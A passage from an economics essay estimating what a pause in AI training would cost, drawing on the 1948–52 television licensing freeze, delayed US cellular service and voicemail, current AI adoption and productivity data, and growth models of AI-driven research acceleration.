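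Then several companies announced that they had perfected colour television. Senator Edwin Johnson, who chaired the committee overseeing the FCC, wanted colour settled before the channel plan. The FCC expected its hearings on colour to take about three weeks, but they took a year. It chose a system developed by the network CBS, but the Korean War held up production, and by the time manufacturers could get materials again the system was obsolete. The FCC then returned to the channel plan, and in April 1952 it adopted a version much like the one it had proposed nearly three years earlier, in July 1949.

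Even then, new stations were slow to appear. Television Digest counted 491 applications by early July 1952, but only 14 stations went on the air that year, not counting those authorised before the freeze. The FCC had a backlog, and the war had made some materials scarce.

If a six-month AI pause also stretched to three and a half years, the undiscounted loss in the earlier example of a 20 percent gain in output would rise sevenfold, from 10 to 70 percent of a year's output. We can't judge from one case how likely such an overrun is, and historians are more likely to write about a halt that dragged on than about one that ended on time. But the reasons for the overrun could easily recur. The freeze had no fixed end date, and officials added a second dispute to the one they had set out to resolve.

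The freeze also benefited CBS and NBC, which had signed up many of the early stations and had 51 of the 63 television markets to themselves while it lasted. The smaller network DuMont warned that it might not survive without more stations, and it closed in 1955. An AI pause could similarly protect whichever companies had the best models when it began.

Part of the lasting damage came from the new channel plan, not the freeze itself. The plan put about 72 percent of station assignments on UHF, and the number of UHF stations fell between 1954 and 1960 because few viewers could receive them. In 1962 Congress let the FCC require that all new sets receive UHF.

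### What television did to spending and work

*Television and American consumerism* (Kim 2022) compares counties with and without local television during the freeze. Retail sales grew more in counties with television, enough to put one about 3 to 4 percent ahead of a county without television that started with equal sales. Cars made up a third of the difference, and television advertising increased sales of durable goods only.

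This doesn't show 3 to 4 percent more economic growth, because retail sales measure what people buy, and families might have paid for their new cars by saving less or borrowing more. The factories that built the cars were also mostly in other counties. The two groups of counties are hard to compare because television reached larger and richer cities first, as Angelucci and colleagues point out in a 2020 version of their paper. The freeze was unexpected, which makes the comparison fairer, especially between cities that just made the cutoff and those that just missed it.

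Television may even have lowered output a little. Fenton and Koenig (2025) find in *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations* that the launch of a station reduced the probability of working by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because more older people retired. If they retired because television made their free time more enjoyable, they were better off, but GDP reflects only the lost work.

### The delay of mobile phones

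The best-known estimate of what such a delay costs consumers is by the economist Jerry Hausman. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman 1997) dates workable cellular technology to the early 1970s, but American service began only in late 1983, when people in Japan and Scandinavia already had mobile phones. The FCC couldn't decide whether to license AT&T, the telephone monopoly that had invented the system, or its rivals, or both. In the early 1980s it settled on two companies per city. It planned to choose the second company through hearings, but these looked likely to get stuck in legal disputes, so it encouraged applicants to form partnerships and later drew lots in smaller markets. Hausman puts the delay at seven to ten years and uses ten in the calculation.

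His method treats a ban as if the regulator had set the price so high that nobody would buy. The lowest such price is called the virtual price. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how demand responds to price. Hausman used data from the 30 largest metropolitan areas in 1989–93, adjusting for income, population, commuting time and regulation. A 10 percent higher price meant about 5 percent fewer subscribers (an elasticity of −0.51).
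2. Extend this demand curve upwards to the virtual price.
3. Add up the difference between what subscribers would have been willing to pay and what they actually paid. Economists call this consumer surplus.
4. Work out what the surplus would have been in 1983 if service had started ten years earlier.

The simplest version assumes that the demand curve is a straight line. In 1996 about 42 million subscribers paid an average of $48.84 a month. With an elasticity of −0.51, the line reaches zero subscribers when the price is 48.84 / 0.51 = $96 higher, at about $145. The surplus is the area of a triangle:

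½ × 42 million × $96 × 12 months = about $24 billion a year

This matches Hausman's low estimate of $24.2 billion. (Hausman gives a virtual price of $97, but with these subscriber numbers, a straight demand curve ending there would yield about $12 billion.) Demand probably doesn't follow a straight line, because a few customers would pay far more than the rest. Using a curved line, Hausman gets $49.8 billion.

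Hausman assumes that if mobile phones had arrived ten years earlier, the American market in 1983 would have been roughly what it was in 1994. If phones had also cost what they did in 1994, the loss in 1983 alone would have been $49.8 billion. If they had cost 50 percent more, it would have been $33.5 billion, or about 0.7 percent of American GDP that year. If demand had also been half as large, it would have been $16.7 billion. Hausman's later summary in *New Products and Price Indices* puts the total cost of the delay at close to $100 billion. An earlier study by Rohlfs, Jackson and Kelley had estimated $85 billion.

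### How much of the estimate survives criticism

In a comment published alongside Hausman's paper, the economist Ariel Pakes found the low estimate believable, since the businessperson who most valued a mobile phone would surely have paid more than $100 a month. He had less faith in the statistical method, because the answer depends on how people would behave at prices nobody has charged. Hausman's curved demand line implies an infinite surplus, so he gets $49.8 billion only by ignoring prices above those of 1985. I therefore put little weight on the top of the range.

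Pakes also listed effects that the estimate leaves out. Phone companies lost profits, and inventors may have abandoned other ideas because they expected similar delays. But without the delay, AT&T might have raised the price of ordinary calls once it also sold mobile ones, although regulators controlled most of those prices.

Rosston, then an economist at the FCC, raised the more serious objection that mobile phone service in the 1970s could have cost far more than the 50 percent extra Hausman allowed for, because handsets were still $2,600 in 1983 and only fell to $250 by 1991. With a straight-line demand curve, a 50 percent higher price reduces the annual surplus from $24 billion to about $13 billion. A doubled price reduces it to $6 billion, and at triple the price almost nobody subscribes.

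Much of the ten-year delay may therefore have cost consumers little, because they would have had to wait for cheaper electronics anyway. Most of the loss probably came from the last years before 1983.

Rosston also pointed out that the FCC's decisions of 1974 and 1975 would have given each area a single operator. If the FCC had acted sooner, it might have created a monopoly, so the delay may have led to some competition. Hausman calculated his figures by comparing the delay with a world in which the FCC made its eventual decision earlier.

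### When people have a substitute

Hausman also studied voicemail supplied through the telephone network. AT&T asked to offer it in 1981, but the FCC refused to allow it as part of AT&T's ordinary phone service, fearing that local phone charges would subsidise voicemail. A court then broke up AT&T and barred the new local companies from offering voicemail at all. The FCC reversed its position in 1986, but this did not end the delay because the court's ban lasted until 1988. Customers waited until 1990 for the service.

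Hausman estimates that this delay lasted five to seven years and cost consumers about $1 billion in 1988. Demand for voicemail was much more sensitive to price than demand for mobile phones, with an elasticity of −1.61, presumably because people could buy an answering machine instead. Assuming a straight-line demand curve, each dollar spent on voicemail gave customers about 31 cents of surplus, compared with 98 cents for mobile phones.

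During an AI pause, people could still use the models already on sale in place of the delayed ones, so applying Hausman's method to the whole value of AI would greatly overstate the loss.

### Why later adoption doesn't repay the wait

Suppose a new service launched on time would be worth $2 billion to consumers in year one, $4 billion in year two and $6 billion in year three. If it launches a year late but spreads unusually fast, it might be worth nothing in year one, $3 billion in year two and $6 billion in year three. Adoption has caught up by year three, but consumers have lost $3 billion. They would recover that loss only if the service were worth more in some later year than it would have been without the delay.

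Consumers can make a delayed purchase after a pause ends, but they can't recover the use they missed. A family in Mobile that would have bought a television in 1949 could buy one in 1953 instead, but it would still have missed more than three years of programmes. Statistics on sales or GDP might show a rebound after a pause and so understate the loss to consumers.

### What the cases can't tell us about AI

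Television, mobile phones and voicemail were mostly single products, and the studies measure benefits to consumers, or effects on shopping or work. None estimates how much the delays reduced national productivity growth. A pause in AI could affect many industries at once, including research, so we can't estimate its cost by scaling up Hausman's multibillion-dollar figures.

Each delay was also limited to one country. Hausman thinks the FCC might have taken even longer over mobile phones if foreign companies hadn't launched them first. A worldwide AI pause would remove that pressure, which might make the pause more likely to last longer than planned.

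Governments have never paused a general purpose technology worldwide, so we have no example of how quickly research would recover. Even during the television freeze, engineers kept working on colour, and their progress helped make the system the FCC chose in 1950 obsolete. A halt in AI training would interrupt much of the equivalent work on AI.

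## How fast AI is spreading and raising productivity

Americans took up generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, faster than the personal computer or the internet, but so far it has done little for national productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper with most of its analysis from June 2026, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Electricity and computers went through a similar phase. How long it lasts for AI depends on why people use AI so little, and the same reasons largely determine how much growth a pause in training would sacrifice.

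### Many users, little use

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports survey data showing that 45 percent of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT launched. The internet had reached 20 percent two years after its first mass-market product, and the personal computer had reached 20 percent after three, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). Generative AI's lead is narrower at work, where an earlier version of the paper found that it had spread only as fast as the personal computer, though the latest version finds that it spread faster.

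AI has spread this fast partly because it costs little to try. An office that wanted computers in the early 1980s had to buy them first. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) points out that generative AI runs on existing digital infrastructure and that people can use it just by typing or speaking. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as an adopter, as does a programmer who works with it all day.

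The adoption rate also depends on what a survey counts. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, but that 78 percent of the workforce worked at one that had. Both figures can be right because most firms are tiny, and the large firms that employ most people are the most likely to use AI. In the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), 45 percent of workers reported using AI for their jobs in May 2026, up from 33 percent in August 2024. The bank's FRED Blog gives much smaller estimates for the hours involved.

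| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Workers whose firm has adopted AI | 78 percent | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 45 percent | St. Louis Fed |
| Workers who used it every day in the past week | 12 percent | Allen |
| Work hours in which people use it | 6.3 percent | FRED Blog |
| Work hours it saves | 2.2 percent | FRED Blog |

AI use is also spread thinly across jobs. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But most of the people who do a particular task, such as preparing a research report, use AI for it in fewer than 3 percent of tasks. Executives are more likely to use AI than workers in general. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, and more than two-thirds of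 the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

### The national figures

If workers used all the time AI saves them, 2.2 percent of hours, to produce more, output per hour would be about 2 percent higher than without AI. An Economist article, reprinted by The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (2026), makes a similar calculation for a single year and finds that AI added 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points to productivity growth. The article calls this "almost certainly too generous", since some people spend the saved time on easier work or on correcting poor AI output. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity over the past three years.

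American productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the rise mostly predates generative AI. EIG, an economic policy group, also doubts that AI started the rise, because AI investment was still small when it began and Americans were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusual rates after the pandemic. AI may well be contributing by now, though its effect on GDP is currently more visible through construction. Carollo and colleagues expect spending on data centres to exceed 2 percent of GDP by the end of 2027, although about half of it goes on imports. That spending is a poor measure of how productive AI makes the firms that use it.

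Steam took 61 years to add 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker, electricity took 37, and computers took 15 or less. AI passed that mark little more than three years after ChatGPT's release, by the Economist's estimate. If only half of the saved time became output, the estimate drops to about 0.13 to 0.25 points, and AI may not have passed the mark yet. The comparison is loose because the older figures come from growth accounting, while the Economist's relies on people's own guesses about how much time they save. Still, AI now looks unlikely to take several decades to reach 0.2 points. Nobody can yet calculate when half of AI's productivity gain will have arrived, because the eventual total is unknown.

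### More code, little more software

Experiments on single tasks find much larger productivity gains than those in the national figures. Baily and colleagues list several, including one in which call centre staff became 14 percent more productive and another in which programmers finished tasks 56 percent faster. One reason for the gap, Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, is that researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to use it well. Most workers get neither the instruction nor the training.

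Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 percent. The increase was 140 percent with agents that write code alongside the developer and 180 percent with agents that work alone. But developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out only 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that people can install.

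Comparing 180 with 30 percent slightly exaggerates the loss. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The fairer comparison is 140 with 30 percent, which is still a steep drop.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and this human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose code and review matter equally, and each starts at 1. With this elasticity, output is:

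(½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent, and even an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 percent. But if the code doubles and review also improves by 10 percent, output rises by 32 percent. Once AI has made code plentiful, even small improvements in the later stages raise output considerably. Firms could make some of these improvements during a pause, for instance by moving staff from writing code to reviewing it. Better models could also take over more of the review, and Demirer and colleagues expect future gains to depend on both.

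New apps have multiplied in the big app stores since 2025, but people use the new arrivals no more in total than they used earlier ones. Either many of the apps are poor or users haven't found them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which is a serious gap because we would expect many of the complements to AI to be software of this kind.

### More ideas than scientists can test

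Science has a similar bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu. AI helps with analysis, coding and writing, so more work now waits for experiments and for people to check results.

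A longer backlog of ideas can help, because a laboratory that can run ten experiments a year may learn more if it picks the best ten from 100 ideas instead of from 20. But it still runs only ten, so discoveries won't rise in proportion to ideas. AI has gone much further in mathematics, where checking a proof doesn't require a laboratory. Carollo and colleagues point to the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

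OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) finds that reading and writing account for more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. According to a summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used AI most for work it already did well, not for the problems they considered hardest. All three studies come from companies that sell AI, and the seven hours are the scientists' own estimate. But the companies have no obvious motive to invent the bottlenecks, so that part of the evidence is easier to trust.

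### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues compare generative AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope to judge how long it might keep raising productivity growth. The light bulb stands for inventions whose effect on growth ends once everyone has them, the dynamo for general purpose technologies, and the microscope for technologies that make research more efficient by improving how researchers observe, analyse, communicate or organise their work. They looked for signs that generative AI makes research more efficient in patents, in what companies tell investors and in the topics people ask AI about. They conclude that generative AI is both a general purpose technology and one that makes research more efficient.

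The evidence that AI is a general purpose technology, like the dynamo, has grown stronger since July 2025, because the models have kept improving quickly and more people use them. It is less certain that AI is improving research outside universities, as the microscope did for science. Carollo and colleagues report that companies still use AI relatively little in research and development, where it could do most for long-run growth.

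Neither label shows how large the gain will be. Even if the microscope label fits, the benefits of AI could continue during a pause. Biologists can keep making discoveries for years with a microscope of fixed power, and scientists could do the same with the AI models of 2026 until they had answered most of the questions those models can help with. Halting training would do more damage if the most important questions need better models. Codreanu leans towards that view in the interview with Gamble, saying that tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at" still hold up discovery.

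### What existing models could still yield

There is no good measurement of how much more output we could get from today's models, but the survey figures allow a rough estimate. AI saves 2.2 percent of work hours, and 45 percent of workers use it. If 80 percent used it and each saved as much time as today's users do, the saving would be 2.2 × 80/45 = 3.9 percent. If each user also saved twice as much, it would be 7.8 percent. The third row of the table shows the saving if firms then reorganised around AI and doubled the gain again.

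If AI would eventually raise output by 20 percent, as in the earlier example, 17.8 percentage points of that gain are still to come. In the first row, existing models supply 1.7 of those points and new models must supply the other 16.1, so training dependence is 90 percent.

| Use of existing models | Gain in output | Training dependence if AI eventually adds 20 percent | Training dependence if AI eventually doubles output |
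|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent of workers, same saving each | 3.9 percent | 90 percent | 98 percent |
| 80 percent of workers, twice the saving each | 7.8 percent | 68 percent | 94 percent |
| The same, with reorganisation | 15.6 percent | 24 percent | 86 percent |

The estimate assumes that workers turn every saved hour into output, which is too optimistic. But counting saved hours may miss most of the gains that reorganisation could bring. Electric motors saved factories energy worth less than 1 percent of their total costs, yet full electrification raised output per worker in North Carolina's cotton mills by about 10 percent. The doubling in the third row is a guess, and history would support a larger increase.

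The last column matters more than any of these guesses. The unused potential of today's models offers little reassurance to someone who expects AI to double output, because new models would add far more. But someone who expects a total gain of 20 percent can reasonably think that firms would have plenty left to do with today's models during a pause.

The share of workers using AI rose by 12 percentage points in the 21 months to May 2026. At that pace, the share would reach 80 percent in another five years, and wider use alone would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 1.1 points if the saving per user also doubled. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, or nearly 0.5 points a year, and they presumably assume that the models will get better.

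### Why people don't use AI more

These calculations assume that more people would find today's models useful, and there is good evidence that many would. According to the St. Louis Fed, some workers use AI for far more tasks than others who do similar work, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience with AI explains more of it, since people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks. If one accountant gets a lot out of a model and a colleague who does similar work has never tried it, the model isn't the obstacle. Sometimes the obstacle is permission. Only 17 percent of medical secretaries, who handle records protected by privacy rules, use AI, although a common measure of what AI can do predicts that 61 percent would.

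New features can also bring new uses without a new model. Searches of databases and other electronic sources rose from 0.03 to 0.49 percent of tasks on Anthropic's Claude in 2025, probably because the company had added web search. Appel and colleagues think many firms will have to modernise their data before a model has the information it needs for complex work. That is slow and expensive, but it doesn't require training AI models further.

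The opposite view is that people use AI little because it isn't good enough yet. Each generation of coding tools raised output more than the one before, and Demirer and colleagues find that the effects follow the dates of major model launches. Businesses that build Claude into their own software seem to care more about what it can do than what it costs, so cheaper versions of today's models might not attract many more. The scientists who avoid using AI on their hardest problems may also be making a sensible judgement about its limits. But neither view explains all the reasons that American firms gave Sparks, Meyer and colleagues for not investing in AI. The firms said that the technology was immature and its capabilities uncertain, but also that their workers lacked training and that they worried about privacy.

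Changes in how people use AI can often be explained either by better models or by users' growing experience. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share of Claude conversations in which people handed over a complete task rose from 27 to 39 percent. Appel and colleagues can't tell whether the model had improved or users had learned to trust it. A pause would help separate the two explanations, because the models would stay the same while users kept learning.

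For a pause of a year or two, the case that existing AI still has unused gains to offer seems stronger, at least in ordinary office work, where many people haven't yet learned what their colleagues know about using it. In coding and research, where people already use AI heavily, better models probably matter sooner.

### Could AI speed its own adoption?

When electricity was new, factories needed engineers who could work out how to use it. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI might now do this work itself. A manager could ask a model which of the firm's procedures it could take over, have it write the software that connects it to the firm's records, and have it train the staff. A dynamo could not help redesign a factory, so if AI can do much of this work, the long lags of past technologies are a poor guide to how long AI will take.

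So far the evidence is thin. AI already writes enormous quantities of code, which is one of the main things a firm needs to connect AI to its business, but software releases have risen much less. According to Eastwood, Demirer thinks AI can ease some human bottlenecks, for example by summarising meetings or cutting red tape around approvals, as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. AI also can't override privacy laws or persuade departments to merge.

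The effect of faster adoption on the cost of a pause depends partly on which models cause it. If existing models can speed their own adoption, firms would gain more during the pause but run out of easy improvements sooner. If that takes better models, a pause would delay both the new abilities and the faster adoption of the old ones. Faster adoption also brings the payoff from future models closer, so each year of delay costs more in present value.

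## Growth models of advanced AI and of delaying it

Besides speeding its own adoption, AI might do research and help invent its successors. No past general purpose technology did either on a large scale, so we can't know from history alone whether AI will follow the old pattern. Growth models can show what would have to be true for AI to depart from that pattern.

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026) describes ten-year forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. The range is this wide because forecasters disagree about whether AI will be able to do research. Past general purpose technologies raised the level of output but not its long-run growth rate, because only people could do research and their number grew slowly. If AI can do research, the number of researchers will depend on how many chips companies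 can build and power. Once AI was adding as much to growth as forecast, a one-year delay would leave output 0.1 percent lower at the low end of the range and about a quarter lower at the high end.

### Two percent a year through every invention

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century. Electric power, engines, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time without raising the rate. The Stanford economist Charles Jones suggests in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) that growth might have slowed without these inventions, and that AI may be the latest one to keep it at 2 percent for a while longer.

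Delay lowers output even on this view. Suppose growth would slip to 1.5 percent without AI. A one-year delay would then leave output about half a percent lower for as long as AI sustains growth, even though the observed growth rate would never rise. This growth effect is easy to miss because it is measured against a slowdown that didn't happen.

Jones's main argument for gradual change is that production needs many tasks to go right, and the ones that machines can't do are weak links that hold back the rest. Computers are everywhere, but only a few percent of American output goes to pay for them, because their prices fell so fast.

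A small calculation shows how weak links limit growth. Take an economy in which people do all the work, and let AI take over, at no cost, the tasks that account for a share s of spending. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones. If tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output rises to

1 / (1 − s)²

times its old level. That is about double for s = 30 percent, four times for 50 percent and a hundred times for 90 percent. If AI stays stuck at 30 percent of tasks, the doubling is all the economy gets, however good AI becomes at them. That is a level effect. Growth stays high only while AI keeps taking over new tasks, and the last tasks matter most.

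Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, fit a model of this kind to American data. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, so handing tasks to machines raises growth. In the simulations Jones presents, automation produces new ideas, which allow more automation. Jones summarizes the result as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" In such a model, a one-year delay would reduce output only slightly for decades, then by more and more as growth picked up. An earlier paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, shows that growth can stay steady even when machines do nearly everything, if the remaining tasks are essential enough. Essential research tasks that improve slowly can prevent an explosion of ideas in the same way.

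### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas expect growth well below 10 percent, but they stress that nothing in standard theory rules out much faster growth. Normally, a firm that keeps buying machines runs short of people to work with them, so each new machine adds less than the last. If machines could do every job, this brake would disappear, and the economy would grow at

share of output invested ÷ years of output that the capital stock is worth − depreciation

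Replacing labour makes rapid growth possible, but how rapid depends on how much a dollar of machines can produce. Suppose the economy invests 25 percent of its output, its capital is worth 3.5 years of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or about 2 percent a year, no faster than today. If AI made capital so productive that the economy needed only one year's worth of output in capital, growth would be 20 percent. If a one-year delay postponed this growth effect, the rise from 2 to 20 percent, output would be about 16 percent lower from then on.

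Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth needs five assumptions to hold together:

- automation spreads quickly across the whole economy;
- people go on spending heavily on the things that machines now make;
- someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the value;
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively as a result.

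The assumption about spending is less obvious than the others. If productivity grows by 30 percent a year in industries that account for a tenth of spending, those industries add 3 percentage points to annual growth. Suppose their prices then fall and people spend the savings on childcare, live music or land, so that the industries' share of spending drops to a twentieth. The same productivity growth then adds only 1.5 points.

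Moll and Imas have bet that American growth in GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. But other models produce double-digit growth without all five assumptions. In GATE, a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20 percent when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Epoch AI also argues in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI's economic value won't come mainly from faster research. If that is right, most of the growth lost to a pause would come from delaying the replacement of ordinary labour, and growth could be very fast even if AI turned out to be mediocre at research.

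Investors are counting on more growth from AI than the cautious forecasts predict. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the capital spending of five technology companies, which was $155 billion in 2022 and is expected to reach about $755 billion in 2026. For this spending to break even, productivity in the AI sector has to rise about 2.7-fold. That alone would add 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and further jumps of the same size could bring the total to 58 points. Each jump raises the level of GDP once, but a lasting chance of new jumps raises expected long-run growth to about 7 percent a year. The estimate assumes that the companies have judged their investment correctly, so it is too high if they are overbuilding.

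### When AI does the research

Most economists who expect AI to break the historical pattern base their argument on the way an economy produces ideas. A standard equation is

growth rate of ideas = k × R / A^b

where R is the effort that goes into research, A is the stock of ideas so far, k is a constant, and b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use b = 2.86 for the whole economy. Each doubling of A then makes further progress about seven times as hard. To keep ideas growing at 1.67 percent a year, research effort has to grow by 4.8 percent a year.

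If AI doubles research effort once and for all, the growth rate of ideas also doubles at first, then falls back as the easier ideas run out. In the end the stock of ideas is about 27 percent larger than it would have been, since 2^(1/2.86) = 1.27. So even a large increase in research doesn't permanently raise the growth rate unless research effort keeps increasing.

It might continue if better ideas themselves produce more research. Suppose every 1 percent rise in A raises R by f percent. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(f − b), and it accelerates by itself if

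f > b

This condition is hard to meet in the economy as a whole, where a 1 percent improvement in technology would have to raise research effort by almost 3 percent. It is easier to meet in AI software. If a new method makes a model twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much automated research, so f is 1 and progress accelerates if b is below 1.

We can estimate b from the past by dividing the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of efficiency. If effort doubled over some period while efficiency tripled, b would be about 0.63. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency would then take about 23 percent less time than the one before. If the first took a year, infinitely many doublings would take less than four and a half years. Economists call this a singularity, though in practice some limit would stop it first. If b were 1.25 instead, each doubling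 would take 19 percent longer than the last, so efficiency growth would slow.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this to several research sectors that help one another, and add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and just 5 percent of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition with economic feedback as future work, so the six-year figure rests on one set of assumptions rather than on measurement.

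Computing power might also be a bottleneck. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI research needs chips for experiments and data for training, as well as researchers. Better chips have long powered the tools engineers use to design chips, so feedback loops are not new. More researchers may also be a poor substitute for better ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises simpler models because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, a leading AI researcher. It distinguishes efficiency, which gives more research from the same chips, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

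If a pause stopped capability from advancing, engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, so AI would do more of the research it can already do. But the tasks left to people would soon limit the pace of research, and the self-sustaining loop would probably not start.

AI's results in mathematics are the best evidence so far that it can do original research. The Riemann hypothesis was resolved in November 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in 1992–2025 combined. Mathematics no longer fits Shenk's observation in May that scientific productivity showed no upward turn. The results make it hard to argue that AI can only recombine what people already know. They are weaker evidence about b and about fields that depend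 on experiments, because mathematics needs no laboratory and computers can often check its proofs.

People who accept all this can still disagree about timing. Ege Erdil, who helped develop the GATE model, gave his forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. He gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. With a discount rate 2 percentage points above baseline growth, moving the payoff from 2028 to 2040 reduces the present cost of a year's delay by about a fifth. Erdil's later date therefore lowers the estimated cost of a pause much less than a low estimate of AI's eventual effect would.

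If growth does accelerate by itself, a one-year delay is worse than an ordinary growth effect, because the delayed economy is always missing roughly the latest year of growth. If growth rises from 5 to 10 to 20 percent in successive years, the gap in output also rises from about 5 to 10 to 20 percent. The gap closes only if the acceleration ends at some ceiling, which the delayed economy then reaches later.

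### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built the model behind the three scenarios of the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company. Without AI, GDP grows by 2 percent a year. With AI, the rise in total factor productivity is approximately

labour's share of income × share of work AI can affect × how often people use it there × gain per use

In the substantial scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, or about 3 percent by 2030. (The gain is in logarithms, so 0.45 means a 57 percent rise in productivity on the work in question.) GDP rises by more than 8 percent because AI moves work from people to machines, and firms respond by building a capital stock 14 percent larger than it would otherwise be.

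| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20 percent | 30 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35 percent | 57 percent | 123 percent |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6 percent | +8.3 percent | +32.4 percent |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.4 percent | 5.4 percent | 15.4 percent |
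| GDP lost in 2030 if AI's whole effect comes a year late | 0.4 percent | 3.3 percent | 12.5 percent |

The last row applies the delay formula to the growth rates above it. In the final year of the modest scenario, AI adds 0.4 percentage points to growth, about what steam added at its peak. In the substantial scenario it adds 3.4 points, more than twice what computers added in their best decade. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's future, and the median result, growth of 5.3 percent, was close to the substantial scenario.

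Even the extreme scenario has only a level effect. Research spending depends on GDP, so a richer economy does more research, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. New ideas don't make AI better in this model. Korinek and colleagues instead include any self-improvement in the gains they assume for each use of AI, and they call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound. They stop at 2030, but we can extend their equations to the case where AI does all office and professional work at no cost. Total factor productivity would then rise about 2.6-fold and stop, and a delayed economy would reach the same level later.

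The extreme scenario is also relevant to Moll and Imas's list, because growth reaches 15 percent with almost no contribution from faster research in the rest of the economy. But the scenario requires AI itself to improve very quickly, which may be possible only if AI does much of the AI research.

The model can also separate the effect of a halt in training from that of delaying both training and adoption. Suppose that for one year AI doesn't become able to do more kinds of work or help more with each, but adoption continues on schedule. In the substantial scenario, the productivity gain by 2030 is 2.5 percent instead of 3.2 percent. If adoption also stalls for a year, the gain is 1.8 percent. The halt in training alone causes about half of the loss from delaying both, so training dependence is about 50 percent. It is about 37 percent in the modest scenario and 56 percent in the extreme one.

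These shares could be too high, because Korinek and colleagues base their starting estimate of what AI can affect on the tasks people already use Claude for, so some of the later increase could come from people finding new uses for existing models. The shares could also be too low if people are adopting AI mainly because it keeps getting better.

### Waiting before using a risky technology

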